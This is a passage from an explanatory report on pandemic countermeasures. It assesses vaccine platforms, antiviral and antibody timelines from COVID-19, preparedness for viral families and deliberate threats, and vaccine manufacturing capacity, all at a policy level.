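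A viral-vector vaccine delivers its instructions inside a carrier virus, which scientists have altered so that it doesn't cause disease. AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine used a chimpanzee cold virus. Developers swap one gene and keep the rest. But the immune system can learn to attack the carrier as well as the antigen, so a second vaccine built on the same carrier may work less well in people who have had the first.

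To make a protein vaccine, a factory grows the antigen in cells, purifies it and usually adds an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Protein vaccines have been used for decades, and many keep well in an ordinary refrigerator. But each protein grows and folds differently, so developers have to rework more of the process for every new target.

CEPI scores vaccine platforms on criteria that include how easily they adapt, how well regulators know them and whether factories are ready. It found that no platform suits every outbreak, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). The most advanced platforms can be a poor fit for countries with few freezers or for people who are hard to reach for a second dose.

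### What the genetic sequence leaves open

In *Defending Against the Next Bioweapon*, Coller (2026) calls mRNA the only countermeasure that can keep up with engineered pathogens. He writes that scientists can design a countermeasure in hours once they have a pathogen's genome. Jeff Coller is an RNA biologist at Johns Hopkins University whose laboratory contributed to the design of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, and he discloses a commercial stake in RNA medicines.

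Scientists can design a vaccine candidate within hours, as Coller says, but whether it protects anyone depends on factors that can't be read directly from the sequence.

Vaccine designers need to know which part of the pathogen to target. Some viruses have a few dozen proteins and others well over a hundred, and antibodies against most of these proteins do little to prevent infection. The best targets are usually on the surface, where an antibody can block the virus from entering a cell.

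Vaccine platforms also need the target protein in the right shape. For about half a century, developers failed to make a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of serious lung infections in babies and older people. The protein RSV uses to enter cells changes shape during entry, and antibodies against the later shape protect poorly. In 2013 scientists worked out how to hold the protein in its earlier shape, and regulators approved the first RSV vaccines ten years later.

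Finally, they need to know which immune response protects. Antibodies are enough for many viruses. Other pathogens live inside cells, where antibodies can't reach them, and the body may need T cells, which can kill infected cells. A platform that reliably produces antibodies might therefore not protect against these pathogens. For tuberculosis, scientists still don't have an agreed measure of protection after a century of vaccination.

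### Why SARS-CoV-2 was a favourable case

Before COVID-19 appeared, research on SARS and MERS had already shown which protein a vaccine should target and in what shape. The virus was also fairly easy to vaccinate against in other ways. Most infected people recovered, which showed that the human immune system could clear the virus. Antibodies against one surface protein were enough to prevent most illness. The virus mutated, but the first vaccines still matched it well when they reached the public, and they kept protecting against severe disease after the match weakened.

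HIV offers none of these advantages. It mutates so quickly that one patient can carry many different versions, and a dense coat of sugars covers its surface protein, shielding it from the immune system. It also inserts its genes into the patient's own DNA, where they can stay inactive for years. Almost nobody clears the infection naturally, so scientists have very few examples of successful immunity to copy.

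Johnson & Johnson used the same viral vector in its vaccines against COVID-19 and HIV. The COVID-19 vaccine was about 67% effective against moderate to severe illness in its main trial. The Imbokodo trial tested the HIV vaccine, which used different genes and an added protein, in about 2,600 young women in southern Africa. In 2021 the company reported efficacy of about 25%, with a margin of error that included no effect. The company knew the platform well by then, so the difference in efficacy probably came mostly from the target virus.

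### Recent results from large mRNA trials

Moderna has since tested its mRNA platform on several other targets, with mixed results.

| Target | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cytomegalovirus (CMV) | About 7,500 women aged 16 to 40 in 13 countries | 6% to 23% efficacy, against a hoped-for 50% or so |
| Norovirus | Target of 27,776 adults | Missed the threshold for early success; trial continued |
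| Seasonal influenza | Adults aged 50 and over | 26.6% better than a standard-dose vaccine |

CMV is a common virus that can cause birth defects if a woman catches it during pregnancy. According to The Pharma Letter's *Moderna ends development of congenital CMV vaccine after late-stage failure* (2025), Moderna's late-stage trial was the largest ever for a CMV vaccine, and the vaccine's efficacy varied with how the researchers defined a case. The vaccine was generally well tolerated but didn't prevent many infections.

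In *Reflecting on Moderna's Phase 3 CMV Vaccine Readout*, Moderna's chief executive treats the CMV trial result as little evidence about the platform (Bancel, 2025). He says CMV has resisted every vaccine technology for decades, and that this was the company's only trial whose main aim was to prevent infection, which is harder than preventing illness. He counts eight of the eleven products Moderna prioritised after the pandemic as either approved or having proof of concept.

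Bancel has an obvious interest in this reading. Bloomberg Law's *Moderna Vaccine Fails to Stop Virus Tied to Birth Defects* (2025) described a company under pressure to find new uses for mRNA as sales of its COVID-19 vaccine fell. His explanation is still plausible, but it gives little reason to rely on vaccines as a backstop. If the vaccine failed because CMV is a hard target, even a good platform may not produce a working vaccine against another hard target. Moderna also chose its eleven products, presumably favouring those with good prospects, whereas developers responding to an outbreak cannot choose the virus.

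A vaccine has to prevent infection to stop an epidemic. By the coverage formula used earlier, a vaccine with 23% efficacy, even if everyone took it, could stop the spread by itself only if R were below 1.3. With the 50% efficacy Moderna had hoped for, R would have to be below 2.

The norovirus result is less discouraging. Moderna's vaccine did not meet the statistical criteria for early success in an interim analysis, Clinical Trials Arena reported, but the company continued the trial and planned to add another group of volunteers. Interim analyses usually require very strong evidence, so a vaccine can fall short in one and still turn out to work. But the trial's size, as listed in MedPath's *A Study to Investigate the Safety and Efficacy of mRNA-1403*, shows how much effort it can take to find out whether a vaccine works.

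Influenza is a clear success for mRNA vaccines. *First messenger RNA influenza vaccine outperforms standard-dose vaccination* (Shroff, 2026) reports that mFlusiva is the first mRNA influenza vaccine approved in the United States. It led to 26.6% fewer cases than the standard vaccine, which is a different measure from its efficacy compared with no vaccine. For example, if the standard vaccine prevented 40 of every 100 cases, 60 would remain, and mFlusiva would cut those to about 44. The FDA at first unexpectedly declined to review the application, according to CIDRAP's *Phase 3 trial finds Moderna mRNA flu vaccine outperforms standard vaccine*.

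These results suggest that mRNA does best where scientists already know what to target, as they did with influenza after decades of vaccination. The results are not evidence that mRNA is a weak technology. A review in *The Lancet* found mRNA vaccines safe and effective, according to Gavi's *mRNA vaccines safe and effective, confirms Lancet review* (July 2026).

### Preparing for whole families of viruses

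Under the viral family approach, scientists pick a representative virus from each dangerous family before an outbreak, try to find the best target and shape for a vaccine, and test a prototype in people. CEPI says it is also building a "Disease X" library of genetic sequences, details of the proteins that viruses use to attach to cells, and software for designing vaccines quickly.

The third edition of the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's Scorecard, published in January 2026, tracks progress on 13 diseases from 11 viral families that WHO considers high-risk. The table shows vaccine progress up to about September 2025.

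| Viral family | Disease or virus tracked | Vaccine readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Coronaviruses | COVID-19, MERS | Approved for COVID-19; phase 2 trials for MERS |
| Filoviruses | Ebola, Marburg | Approved for the Zaire strain of Ebola; phase 2 for the Sudan strain; none approved for Marburg |
| Orthomyxoviruses | H5N1 influenza | 18 approved; ten more in trials |
| Poxviruses | Mpox | Approved; a version for children in phase 3 |
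| Togaviruses | Chikungunya | Two approved, one of them since suspended in the US |
| Arenaviruses | Lassa fever | Phase 2 |
| Paramyxoviruses | Nipah | Phase 2 |
| Phenuiviruses | Rift Valley fever | Phase 2 |
| Flaviviruses | Zika | None approved; one new candidate in phase 1 |
| Nairoviruses | Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever | None approved; one new candidate in phase 1 |
| Hantaviruses | Hantaan | None in human trials; seven at an earlier stage |

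Hantaviruses are the only one of these families with no vaccine in human trials, according to the Scorecard. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat does not count the older killed-virus vaccines that South Korea and China have used against hantaviruses for decades. Those vaccines show that people can be immunised against a hantavirus, but they don't give developers a modern prototype they could quickly adapt.

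The table overstates how prepared the world is. CEPI's 100-day schedule assumes a well-tested prototype and a new virus that closely resembles it. Roughly speaking, the first five families come close to having a well-tested prototype, and the three with phase 2 trials are approaching that point. For Zika and Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, CEPI's estimate of 150 to 180 days for prototypes with limited human data seems a better guide. For hantaviruses, the estimate would be 200 to 230 days.

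Viruses in the same family can also differ greatly. The measles vaccine is one of the most successful ever made, but it doesn't protect against Nipah, which is also a paramyxovirus. The approved Ebola vaccine targets the Zaire strain, and no vaccine is approved for the Sudan strain. A family can therefore seem well covered because one virus in it has a vaccine, even though others have none.

The response can be very quick when doses for the right virus already exist. Rwanda began a trial of a Marburg vaccine ten days after detecting an outbreak in 2024, according to CEPI's strategy for 2027 to 2031 (CEPI, 2026). Developers had already made the experimental doses, and Rwanda had the people and systems to use them. This is good evidence for preparing vaccines in advance, but it is little guide to how fast the world could respond to a virus for which no doses exist.

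Few of the vaccines in trials are close to approval. Only one candidate on the Scorecard, the children's mpox vaccine, moved into phase 3 during the year. Two Lassa candidates and one for Zika became inactive. Large trials of these vaccines mostly have to wait for an outbreak, and regulators have made little use of the alternatives. The Scorecard found no newly agreed correlates of protection (immune markers that predict whether a vaccine protects people) and no new approvals based on animal studies, which the FDA accepts when trials in people aren't feasible.

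Funding is also fragile. Excluding COVID-19 and two newly added viruses, research funding for the tracked diseases fell by 29% in 2024. The US government supplied all the recorded funding that year for Marburg and MERS, and 97% for Lassa and Hantaan. In August 2025 it ended 22 mRNA projects listed at about $500 million, though the Secretariat thinks this was probably the contracts' maximum value. Coller argues that the cut broke up a research pipeline that defence funding can't replace, because defence programmes mostly buy products for specific threats.

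About 25 viral families infect humans, so roughly 14 are outside the Scorecard. Some of these contain viruses with excellent vaccines, such as polio and hepatitis B. Others, including HIV's family, have no licensed human vaccine. CEPI's projects involved 13 families in 2025, and by 2031 it aims to have given the world a head start on about three quarters of the families that WHO rates high-risk.

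### When someone chooses the pathogen

CEPI and WHO have to decide which virus families to prepare for first, and it makes sense to start with those most likely to cause an outbreak. This works well for natural outbreaks, but a person planning an attack might choose a virus because it has no vaccine.

Suppose that 80% of the natural risk comes from families where a vaccine would arrive in time and work nine times out of ten. The other 20% comes from families where it would do so one time in ten. For a natural outbreak, the chance of a working vaccine is

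0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

In this invented example, q, the chance that the medical response works, is 0.1 for a pathogen that someone deliberately picked from the neglected group. The example shows why an assessor can't apply a q estimated from natural outbreaks unchanged to attacks.

However, attackers are limited by what they can obtain and handle, and by what scientists already know. A pathogen unfamiliar to vaccine developers is usually unfamiliar to attackers too. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni argues that even with an AI system's help, getting a suitable strain and spreading it effectively would remain big obstacles. He thinks states with weapons programmes could manage perfectly well with long-known agents. His low opinion of AI-generated work is probably out of date, but the obstacles he describes are largely physical.

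Several long-known agents are bacteria or toxins. The viral family approach does not directly help against them, and the Scorecard covers only viruses. Doctors would have to rely on existing vaccines, antibiotics and antitoxins, some of which governments stockpile.

AI could also gradually make attackers less dependent on pathogens found in nature. Coller describes an experiment in which researchers used AI models to design 302 viruses that infect bacteria, of which 16 worked. The researchers excluded data on human viruses from the training data, and Coller doesn't think weapons based on such methods are imminent. If the methods could be used to design viruses that infect humans, vaccine developers could face a virus with no close natural relative, and the family approach would give them less of a head start.

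A virus might also come from a family that developers have prepared for but differ enough to escape the immunity people already have, as Omicron did naturally. Platforms handle this fairly well, because developers know the target and can update the sequence, as Moderna did for Omicron. Stockpiled doses would be much less useful, and so would any correlate of protection based on the older virus. If the new virus differed enough, people would also lose the partial protection against severe illness that kept Omicron's death toll down.

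An attack with several pathogens at once would strain every part of the response. Each pathogen would need a vaccine with its own antigen and its own evidence that it works. If scientists had an 80% chance of producing a vaccine in time for any one of three pathogens, and the chances were independent, they would succeed with all three only 51% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because the three projects would compete for the same laboratories, trial sites and regulators. Doctors would also find it harder to tell which disease a patient had. The mRNA influenza vaccine covers three strains in one product, so a combined vaccine is possible in principle, but those strains are closely related and the vaccine's target was already well known.

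Coller thinks fast platforms would help deter attacks because an attacker who could once count on months without a vaccine would no longer know how long a biological weapon would stay effective. He concedes that detecting an attack and getting vaccines to people are harder than designing the vaccines, and delays in either would give an attacker some of that time back. Such deterrence might influence a government planning a military campaign, but it would have little effect on someone who mainly wanted to cause deaths or panic in the first few weeks.

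### Should one policy cover natural and deliberate threats?

Junaid Nabi, a researcher at RAND's School of Public Policy, argues that American policy confuses preparing for pandemics with defending against engineered weapons. In passages that Mauroni quotes, Nabi criticises the 2022 national strategy for treating natural, accidental and deliberate threats as one category. He says the strategy's targets, including the 100-day vaccine, assume that pathogens evolve naturally and that nobody has designed them to evade tests or treatments.

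Nabi also thinks pandemic programmes take money from defences against attack. His main example is disease surveillance, on which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention spends more than $500 million. He says this surveillance looks for natural variants in samples from patients and would miss a designed sequence unlike that of any known organism. He would rather see more spent on tracking unusual equipment purchases, monitoring orders for synthetic DNA, and forensic work to identify an attacker.

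CEPI takes the opposite view, calling for tools that blunt "both natural and deliberate threats alike". A trial network or an mRNA production line works the same way whoever or whatever started the outbreak. Such investments are likely to be useful even if no attack happens. CEPI cites research putting the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 at about 1 in 50 each year, or about 40% over 25 years. Mauroni considers a future pandemic much more probable than an AI-assisted attack, and he questions how much the government should spend on the latter. But he favours separate, specialised programmes for the two and opposes Nabi's proposal to consolidate them.

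Much of this dispute is about budgets, and both sides can be largely right. Most of the measures Nabi wants would make an attack less likely or help to catch the attacker, while vaccines and trial networks would reduce the harm afterwards, so a government needs some of each. Some tools could also address his objection directly. For example, the wastewater sequencing that Esvelt proposes doesn't depend on recognising the organism.

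Nabi's argument matters more for the narrower question of whether to count on vaccines after an AI-enabled attack. General preparations are worth having, but even if they worked well against natural outbreaks, that would be weak evidence that they would work against a pathogen chosen to defeat them.

### Mirror bacteria

The extreme case is a mirror bacterium, which no current platform could be expected to handle. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known life shares one form for its proteins and one for its DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse both, though nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria could evade much of the immune system in people, animals and plants, because immune defences recognise molecules largely by their shape.

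mRNA and viral-vector vaccines rely on the patient's cells to make the antigen, and human cells can't make mirror-image proteins. A factory might make a mirror antigen chemically, but the body struggles to cut such proteins into the fragments that T cells need to see, so the immune response would probably be weak. Many existing antibiotics would also fail against mirror bacteria.

In 2024, the scientists thought that creating a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and they recommended against trying unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Respirators and air filters would still catch mirror bacteria, because they trap particles regardless of their molecular structure.

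## Drugs and antibodies while a vaccine is awaited

Under many pandemic plans, treatments would limit deaths until a vaccine is ready. In 2020, the FDA authorised the first antibody made for COVID-19 on 9 November, only 23 days before Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Paxlovid, a pill Pfizer designed for the virus, came more than a year after the vaccine. Only existing drugs were available much sooner, and most of the ones doctors tried didn't work.

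### What each route produced during COVID-19

The quickest route is to repurpose a drug that already exists for another illness.

Companies can also make a monoclonal antibody. They usually take blood from someone who has recovered, find the immune cells whose antibodies best block the virus, and put the genes for one of those antibodies into hamster cells, which produce it in large tanks.

Developing a new antiviral usually takes longest. Chemists have to find a molecule that disables some part of the virus, reaches the right tissue and doesn't harm the patient.

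As in the vaccine timelines, the table counts days from 11 January 2020.

| Treatment | Route | First step | Outcome | Day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remdesivir | Existing experimental antiviral | US trial began 21 February 2020 | US authorisation, 1 May 2020 | 111 |
| Dexamethasone | Existing steroid | First trial patient, 19 March 2020 | Trial result, 16 June 2020 | 157 |
| Bamlanivimab | Antibody from a survivor | Blood sample, 25 February 2020 | US authorisation, 9 November 2020 | 303 |
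| Paxlovid | New antiviral | Synthesis in July 2020 | US authorisation, 22 December 2021 | 711 |

Dexamethasone is a cheap drug that doctors have used since about 1960. The RECOVERY trial, led from Oxford, showed that it helps against COVID-19. The trial randomly assigned British hospital patients to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several drugs. Of the 6,425 patients in the dexamethasone comparison, 22.9% of those who received the drug died within 28 days, against 25.7% of those who received usual care alone. Among patients on ventilators, the drug cut the death rate from 41.4% to 29.3%. Patients who didn't need oxygen did not benefit and may have done slightly worse.

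The result came only 89 days after the first patient joined, but the trial had started on day 68. If a protocol and hospitals were ready on day 0, a similar trial might just fit into 100 days. It would also need thousands of patients very early in the outbreak. Britain had that many in spring 2020 because its epidemic was so large.

A treatment can arrive on time and still do little to reduce deaths. The 100 Days Mission's target runs from the day WHO declares an international emergency. Remdesivir met it, with authorisation 92 days after the declaration. But a large trial found that the drug reduced hospital patients' risk of death by only about 10%, according to Wang's *Day Zero Antivirals for Future Pandemics*.

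American doctors wrote about 500,000 prescriptions for hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, within weeks. The RECOVERY trial then found that it did not reduce deaths.

The Canadian company AbCellera and its partner Eli Lilly took 97 days to go from a survivor's blood sample to giving bamlanivimab to the first patient, and another 161 days to get it authorised. In an early trial of 452 people who were not in hospital, 1.6% of those treated later needed hospital or emergency care, compared with 6.3% of those on placebo. The evidence was thin because only 14 people needed such care.

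Pfizer's chemists had a head start on Paxlovid because they had worked on a similar compound during the 2003 SARS outbreak. Paxlovid blocks an enzyme that the coronavirus uses to cut its proteins into working pieces. Among unvaccinated, high-risk adults who started treatment within three days of their first symptoms, 0.7% of those given Paxlovid went to hospital or died, compared with 6.5% of those given a placebo. It was by far the most effective of the four treatments, but it arrived after most of the deaths that a fast response could have prevented.

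### How variants defeated the early antibodies

A monoclonal antibody binds to one small patch of the virus, and a mutation there can stop the antibody from working. The FDA had to withdraw or restrict one COVID-19 antibody after another.

| Antibody product | First US authorisation | FDA ended or restricted use | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamlanivimab alone | November 2020 | April 2021 | 5 months |
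| Casirivimab and imdevimab (Regeneron) | November 2020 | January 2022 | 14 months |
| Sotrovimab | May 2021 | April 2022 | 10 months |
| Bebtelovimab | February 2022 | November 2022 | 10 months |
| Evusheld, for prevention | December 2021 | January 2023 | 14 months |

Developers knew that the virus could mutate to escape their antibodies. Regeneron combined two antibodies so that a single mutation would be less likely to make both ineffective. Sotrovimab came from a survivor of SARS in 2003 and targeted a site that the SARS and COVID-19 viruses shared. Omicron and its descendants still escaped these drugs, and by February 2023 the United States had no authorised antibody against the virus itself. Paxlovid kept working because the enzyme it blocks had changed very little.

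Resistance to antibodies is less of a problem in the first 100 days, when the virus has had less time to mutate. Even bamlanivimab lasted five months. Choosing an antibody before an outbreak is riskier, because the new virus may already differ at the site where the antibody binds.

### Grams, infusions and a few days to act

Antibody treatments require large doses. Regeneron's dose was initially 2.4 grams per patient and was later halved to 1.2 grams, while the RECOVERY trial gave hospital patients 8 grams. Even the 1.2-gram dose has 40,000 times as much active ingredient as a dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which contained 30 micrograms of mRNA. At 1.2 grams each, treating a million people would take 1.2 tonnes of purified antibody. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS) reports that production needs expensive plants and materials, and that few factories in poorer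 countries meet the required standard.

Clinics gave most of these antibodies through a drip and then watched the patient for an hour. This required nurses, chairs and a room to keep infectious patients apart from others, when hospitals were short of all three. Pills don't need this staff or space, but one of the two drugs in Paxlovid interacts with many common medicines, so some of the older patients who most needed it couldn't safely take it.

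Timing is usually the harder limit. Wang explains that one infected cell typically releases 10 to 100 virus particles that infect other cells, so the amount of virus in the body grows exponentially. In COVID-19 and influenza, it often peaks around the day symptoms start. Patients who become severely ill a week later are often suffering from their own immune reaction, which antivirals do little to stop. Dexamethasone calms that reaction, which is why it helped the sickest patients.

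Remdesivir's two main results fit this explanation. It did little for people already in hospital, but in a later trial, a three-day course started within a week of first symptoms cut hospital admissions among high-risk patients by 87%. Antibodies showed a similar pattern. In the RECOVERY trial, Regeneron's antibody treatment lowered deaths from 30% to 24% among hospital patients who hadn't yet made their own antibodies, but didn't help those who had.

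Some diseases can be treated later in their course. In a trial during the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, about 34% of patients given either of the two best antibody treatments died, compared with 53% of those given remdesivir. But the odds of death rose by 11% for each day a patient had symptoms before treatment.

To benefit, a patient has to notice symptoms, get a test, see someone who can prescribe, and obtain the drug, all within about five days. If a pill prevents 89% of deaths but reaches in time only 30% of those who need it, it averts 27% of deaths, and f, the share of harm a working response averts, would be 0.27.

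### Treating the sick and protecting the exposed

Treatment slows an epidemic less than it reduces deaths, because people have usually infected others before they start it. Suppose health services treat a share c of infected people, a share a of those people's onward infections would have happened after treatment began, and the drug blocks a share b of these. The reproduction number falls from R to

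R × (1 − c × a × b)

If R is 3, a is 40%, and b and c are both 50%, R falls only to 2.7. Dexamethasone has a b of roughly zero because it doesn't act on the virus.

Giving the drug before infection is much more effective. If half the population takes a drug that prevents 80% of infections and onward spread, R falls from 3 to 1.8. The people who take it are also much less likely to die. The drug then acts like a vaccine, except that protection ends when the drug runs out.

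In trials, baloxavir, an influenza pill, protected household contacts more when they took it themselves than when the patient took it. When patients took it soon after falling ill, 9.5% of their household contacts caught influenza from them, compared with 13.4% with placebo, a reduction of about 29%. When the contacts themselves took it, their risk of influenza illness fell by 86%.

Regeneron's antibodies prevented 81% of symptomatic COVID-19 cases among people living with a patient. IPPS describes a long-lasting influenza drug that, in a trial of 5,000 adults, gave about 76% protection for a whole season after one dose. But a good treatment doesn't always prevent infection. Household contacts who took Paxlovid had about a third fewer infections, a difference that could have been due to chance.

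Prevention also requires far more doses than treatment, because healthy people need them too. Protecting a million people for 100 days with a daily pill takes 100 million pills, and everyone has to keep taking them. A long-acting injection is easier to manage. Doctors can limit the drug to people who have met a patient if the outbreak is slow and contact tracing is good, but in a fast outbreak that soon includes nearly everybody.

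Safety standards are also stricter for drugs given to healthy people. A side effect that harms one person in a thousand may be acceptable when patients are likely to die of the disease, but it would harm 10,000 people if 10 million healthy people took the drug.

### DARPA's 60-day antibody programme

In 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Pandemic Prevention Platform, a programme to deliver protective antibodies within 60 days of identifying a new virus. It funded AbCellera, AstraZeneca, and teams at Duke and Vanderbilt universities to find antibodies faster. Producing antibodies in tanks of cells is slow, so DARPA wanted to inject people with genetic instructions that would make their own bodies produce the antibody for a while.

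In a 2019 rehearsal with Zika virus, the Vanderbilt team took 78 days to get from survivors' blood to antibodies that protected animals. During the COVID-19 pandemic, AbCellera's antibody became bamlanivimab and two from Vanderbilt became Evusheld, so the programme did speed up discovery. But its fastest product took 258 days from blood sample to authorisation, more than four times the target.

Both COVID-19 products were also made in conventional factories. An early trial of an mRNA-encoded antibody against chikungunya showed that volunteers' bodies could make useful amounts of it, but no regulator authorised an antibody of this kind for COVID-19. If one worked well, it would largely remove the problem of manufacturing grams of protein for each patient, but it would still need human trials, which took more than half of bamlanivimab's 303 days.

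### Antibodies designed by computer

AI could remove the need to wait for survivors. Programs can often predict the structure of a viral protein from its genetic sequence, and other programs can then generate candidate antibodies to fit that structure.

Results improved quickly in 2025. A team led by David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington designed antibodies from scratch against targets that included an influenza protein, and electron microscopy confirmed that some bound as planned. Most of the first designs bound weakly, and the team had to improve them in the laboratory. The company Chai Discovery tested no more than 20 designs against each of 52 targets and found at least one binding design for half of the targets. Stanford researchers used a group of AI agents to redesign known antibody fragments for newer coronavirus variants, and two of the 92 designs looked promising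 in binding tests.

All three results are about binding. An antibody can bind to a virus without stopping it from entering cells. One that does stop it may still break down in storage, clear from the body too fast, stick to human tissue or fail to reach the lungs. Some AI-engineered antibodies have got much further. Generate:Biomedicines moved one into late-stage asthma trials in 2025, so antibodies designed with AI can be practical medicines. However, asthma patients are available for trials all year round, and the biology of that antibody's target was already well known.

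The Secretariat's January 2026 review listed AI-enabled drug design for epidemic viruses among preclinical advances, which come before human trials. When doctors began testing treatments against Bundibugyo Ebola that July, the antibodies and antivirals they used had all existed before the outbreak (IPPS, *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75*, 2026).

The COVID-19 dates give a rough idea of how much time better design could save. AbCellera had about 500 candidate antibodies by 12 March 2020, day 61. If AI had supplied equally good ones on day 1, and nothing else had changed, authorisation would have come around day 243.

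AI might help more once an antibody is in use. When a variant defeats one, a program could propose a replacement within days, and regulators might accept laboratory evidence that it works. The FDA did something similar in March 2024, when it authorised pemivibart, an antibody that protects people with weak immune systems from COVID-19, largely because recipients' blood neutralised the virus about as well as an earlier antibody had. That comparison relied on earlier trials linking neutralisation to protection, and no such trials would exist for a new virus.

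### The antiviral pipeline in 2026

The goal of the 100 Days Mission is to have at least two drugs ready for phase 2 trials, the first tests of whether a drug works in patients, for each of the most dangerous viral families. The Secretariat's January 2026 report found that the world is far from this goal. Research funding for treatments fell by 63% in the 2023 financial year and another 39% in 2024, leaving it at about 23% of its 2022 level. Part of the fall was due to the end of the COVID-19 boom, but funding for the other priority diseases also dropped by 31% in 2024, and chikungunya treatments received only $0.5 million.

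Most of the drop in 2024 came from the US National Institutes of Health, which nearly halved its spending, and from industry, which cut its spending by 71%. In 2025 the US government closed its Antiviral Drug Discovery centres, a programme of about $577 million.

Among the tracked diseases, the Secretariat found treatments in phase 3 trials only for chikungunya, Ebola and mpox. All three candidates for MERS had become inactive. No treatments for H5N1 influenza were in human trials, although doctors could try ordinary influenza antivirals.

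In *New Data Show Gaps in Antiviral Pipeline Against High-Risk Viral Threats* (2026), the INTREPID Alliance, an industry group, counted 65 preclinical antiviral compounds for diseases other than COVID-19, up from 29 eighteen months earlier. It credited some of the increase to the centres that had closed. But only 6 of the 14 most dangerous viral families had a new antiviral in human trials, and 3, including the hantaviruses, had nothing new even in the laboratory. INTREPID's members would benefit from the subsidies it recommends, though its count broadly agrees with the Secretariat's.

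The main proposal for filling these gaps is the Therapeutics Development Coalition, a partnership of companies, universities, governments and international organisations. As IPPS first described it, the Coalition would build up the supply of antiviral candidates and agree in advance how they would be tested, approved, manufactured and bought. In January it had an interim board and limited money. It planned to start work on two viral families and settle its permanent governance by the end of 2026.

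Since then, the Coalition's backers have mostly asked for support. In April, IPPS's *Accelerating Action for Pandemic Preparedness in 2026* (2026) called on governments to endorse the Coalition's establishment. Medicines Patent Pool's *MPP at the 79th World Health Assembly (WHA)* lists an invitation-only panel in May on the Coalition's progress. In June, DNDi, a non-profit developer of drugs for neglected diseases, urged governments to finance the Coalition through the UN declaration on pandemics. The UN's July draft promised to promote research partnerships in general, in a paragraph that didn't name the Coalition. None of these documents reports a drug project under way.

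Treatments also have no equivalent of CEPI. IPPS found that responsibility for buying treatments, and for paying to make them before trials finish, is split among many organisations.

Even two drugs per virus family would be a modest safeguard. If each independently had a 30% chance of working against a new virus, there would be a 51% chance that at least one worked. Remdesivir was roughly this kind of drug in January 2020, since doctors had already given it to Ebola patients.

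### Stockpiling broad-spectrum antivirals

A broad-spectrum antiviral works against many viruses, so a government could in principle buy it before knowing which virus it will face. Wang argues that people could then start taking it on "day zero". He favours preventive drugs modelled on the body's own general defences, and co-founded Panoplia Laboratories, a non-profit that develops them.

There is a strong case for stockpiling drugs before an outbreak. When COVID-19 began, the world had about 5,000 courses of remdesivir, and its maker, Gilead, took nine months to reach 500,000. Hydroxychloroquine was available in bulk from the start because people already took it for lupus and arthritis. If an effective drug had been as plentiful, doctors could have used it months before the first vaccine.

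The main scientific obstacle is finding a drug that works against many different viruses. Remdesivir blocks an enzyme that nearly all RNA viruses use to copy themselves, but the enzyme's shape varies between viruses. In laboratory tests, the drug works well against Ebola, coronaviruses and RSV but fails against influenza and chikungunya. Some researchers target features that more viruses share. One approach kills any cell containing long double-stranded RNA, which most viruses produce and healthy cells mostly don't. It reduced the replication of viruses from ten families in cells and from three in mice. Human cells also contain a little of this RNA, so a drug that stayed in the body for months might harm healthy tissue.

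Nasal sprays and inhaled powders that trap viruses avoid some of these difficulties. Inhaling one powder eight hours before infection cut the amount of coronavirus genetic material in monkeys' lungs about 50-fold. One spray stayed in the noses of mice for about eight hours, so users might need several doses a day. Some of these products can be sold without FDA approval because they contain only ingredients already considered safe. That makes them easy to stockpile but gives their makers little reason to pay for trials in people.

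A stockpiled drug may also work less well than hoped when doctors need it. The United States bought tecovirimat in case of smallpox, and the FDA approved it in 2018 based on animal studies and safety tests in people. Doctors could test it on patients once mpox, a related disease, spread. In two randomised trials reported in 2024, it did not heal their sores any faster. The stockpile now seems much less reliable, although the drug might still work against smallpox or if patients took it earlier.

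Drug companies also lack customers between outbreaks. Regulators approve a drug for a particular disease, and companies earn little from a disease that appears once a decade. In Drug Discovery News' *Ebola has no approved antivirals and it is not alone*, INTREPID's chair, James Anderson, calls for a tailored approval route for viruses that cause such infrequent outbreaks. His group also says governments offer too few advance purchase agreements and stockpiling contracts.

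American funding has started to move towards broad-spectrum drugs. In August 2026 the government raised its prize for them to $150 million and named nine early winners, according to ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026). Each receives $2.5 million to look for promising compounds, a very early stage of drug development. The winners cover only the viral families that include dengue and chikungunya.

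A drug with regular buyers is easier to keep in production. Baloxavir sells every influenza season. The Medicines Patent Pool (2026), which negotiates licences so that other companies can make cheaper versions of medicines, signed a licence for baloxavir with its manufacturer, Roche, in May. That could give more countries a supply before the next influenza pandemic. Wang hopes to find a similar market among people with weak immune systems, who need protection from respiratory viruses every year and often respond poorly to vaccines.

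## Making enough doses

The 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready for mass production by day 100, but factories would then need time to make enough doses. After a regulator authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine, companies took about a year to make two doses for 70% of the world's people.

### From DNA to a released vial

In April 2021, a batch of Pfizer's mRNA vaccine took 60 days and passed through factories in three American states. Cott, deBruyn and Corum, in *How Pfizer Makes Its Covid-19 Vaccine*, followed the process, which has five main stages:

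1. DNA template: bacteria multiply in a tank for four days, copying small rings of DNA that carry the gene for the spike protein. Workers extract the rings, and enzymes cut them open over about two days.
2. Active ingredient: other enzymes read the DNA and build mRNA from it within hours. One batch yields up to 7.5 million doses.
3. Formulation: pumps push the mRNA and the fats together, and the mRNA ends up inside tiny bubbles of fat.
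4. Filling: machines sterilise and inspect glass vials, then fill up to 575 a minute. The plant has about 46 hours to get the vaccine into vials and the vials into freezers, because mRNA breaks down in the warm.
5. Testing and release: the plant holds the frozen vials for four weeks while laboratories check samples.

Testing takes more than half of the 60 days. Pfizer originally needed 110 days per batch, according to its *Expanding COVID-19 Manufacturing Efforts to Increase Global Vaccine Access*. *Advances in COVID-19 mRNA vaccine development* reports that the later stages alone, from building the mRNA to releasing the product, take about 10 days of production and 40 days in total.

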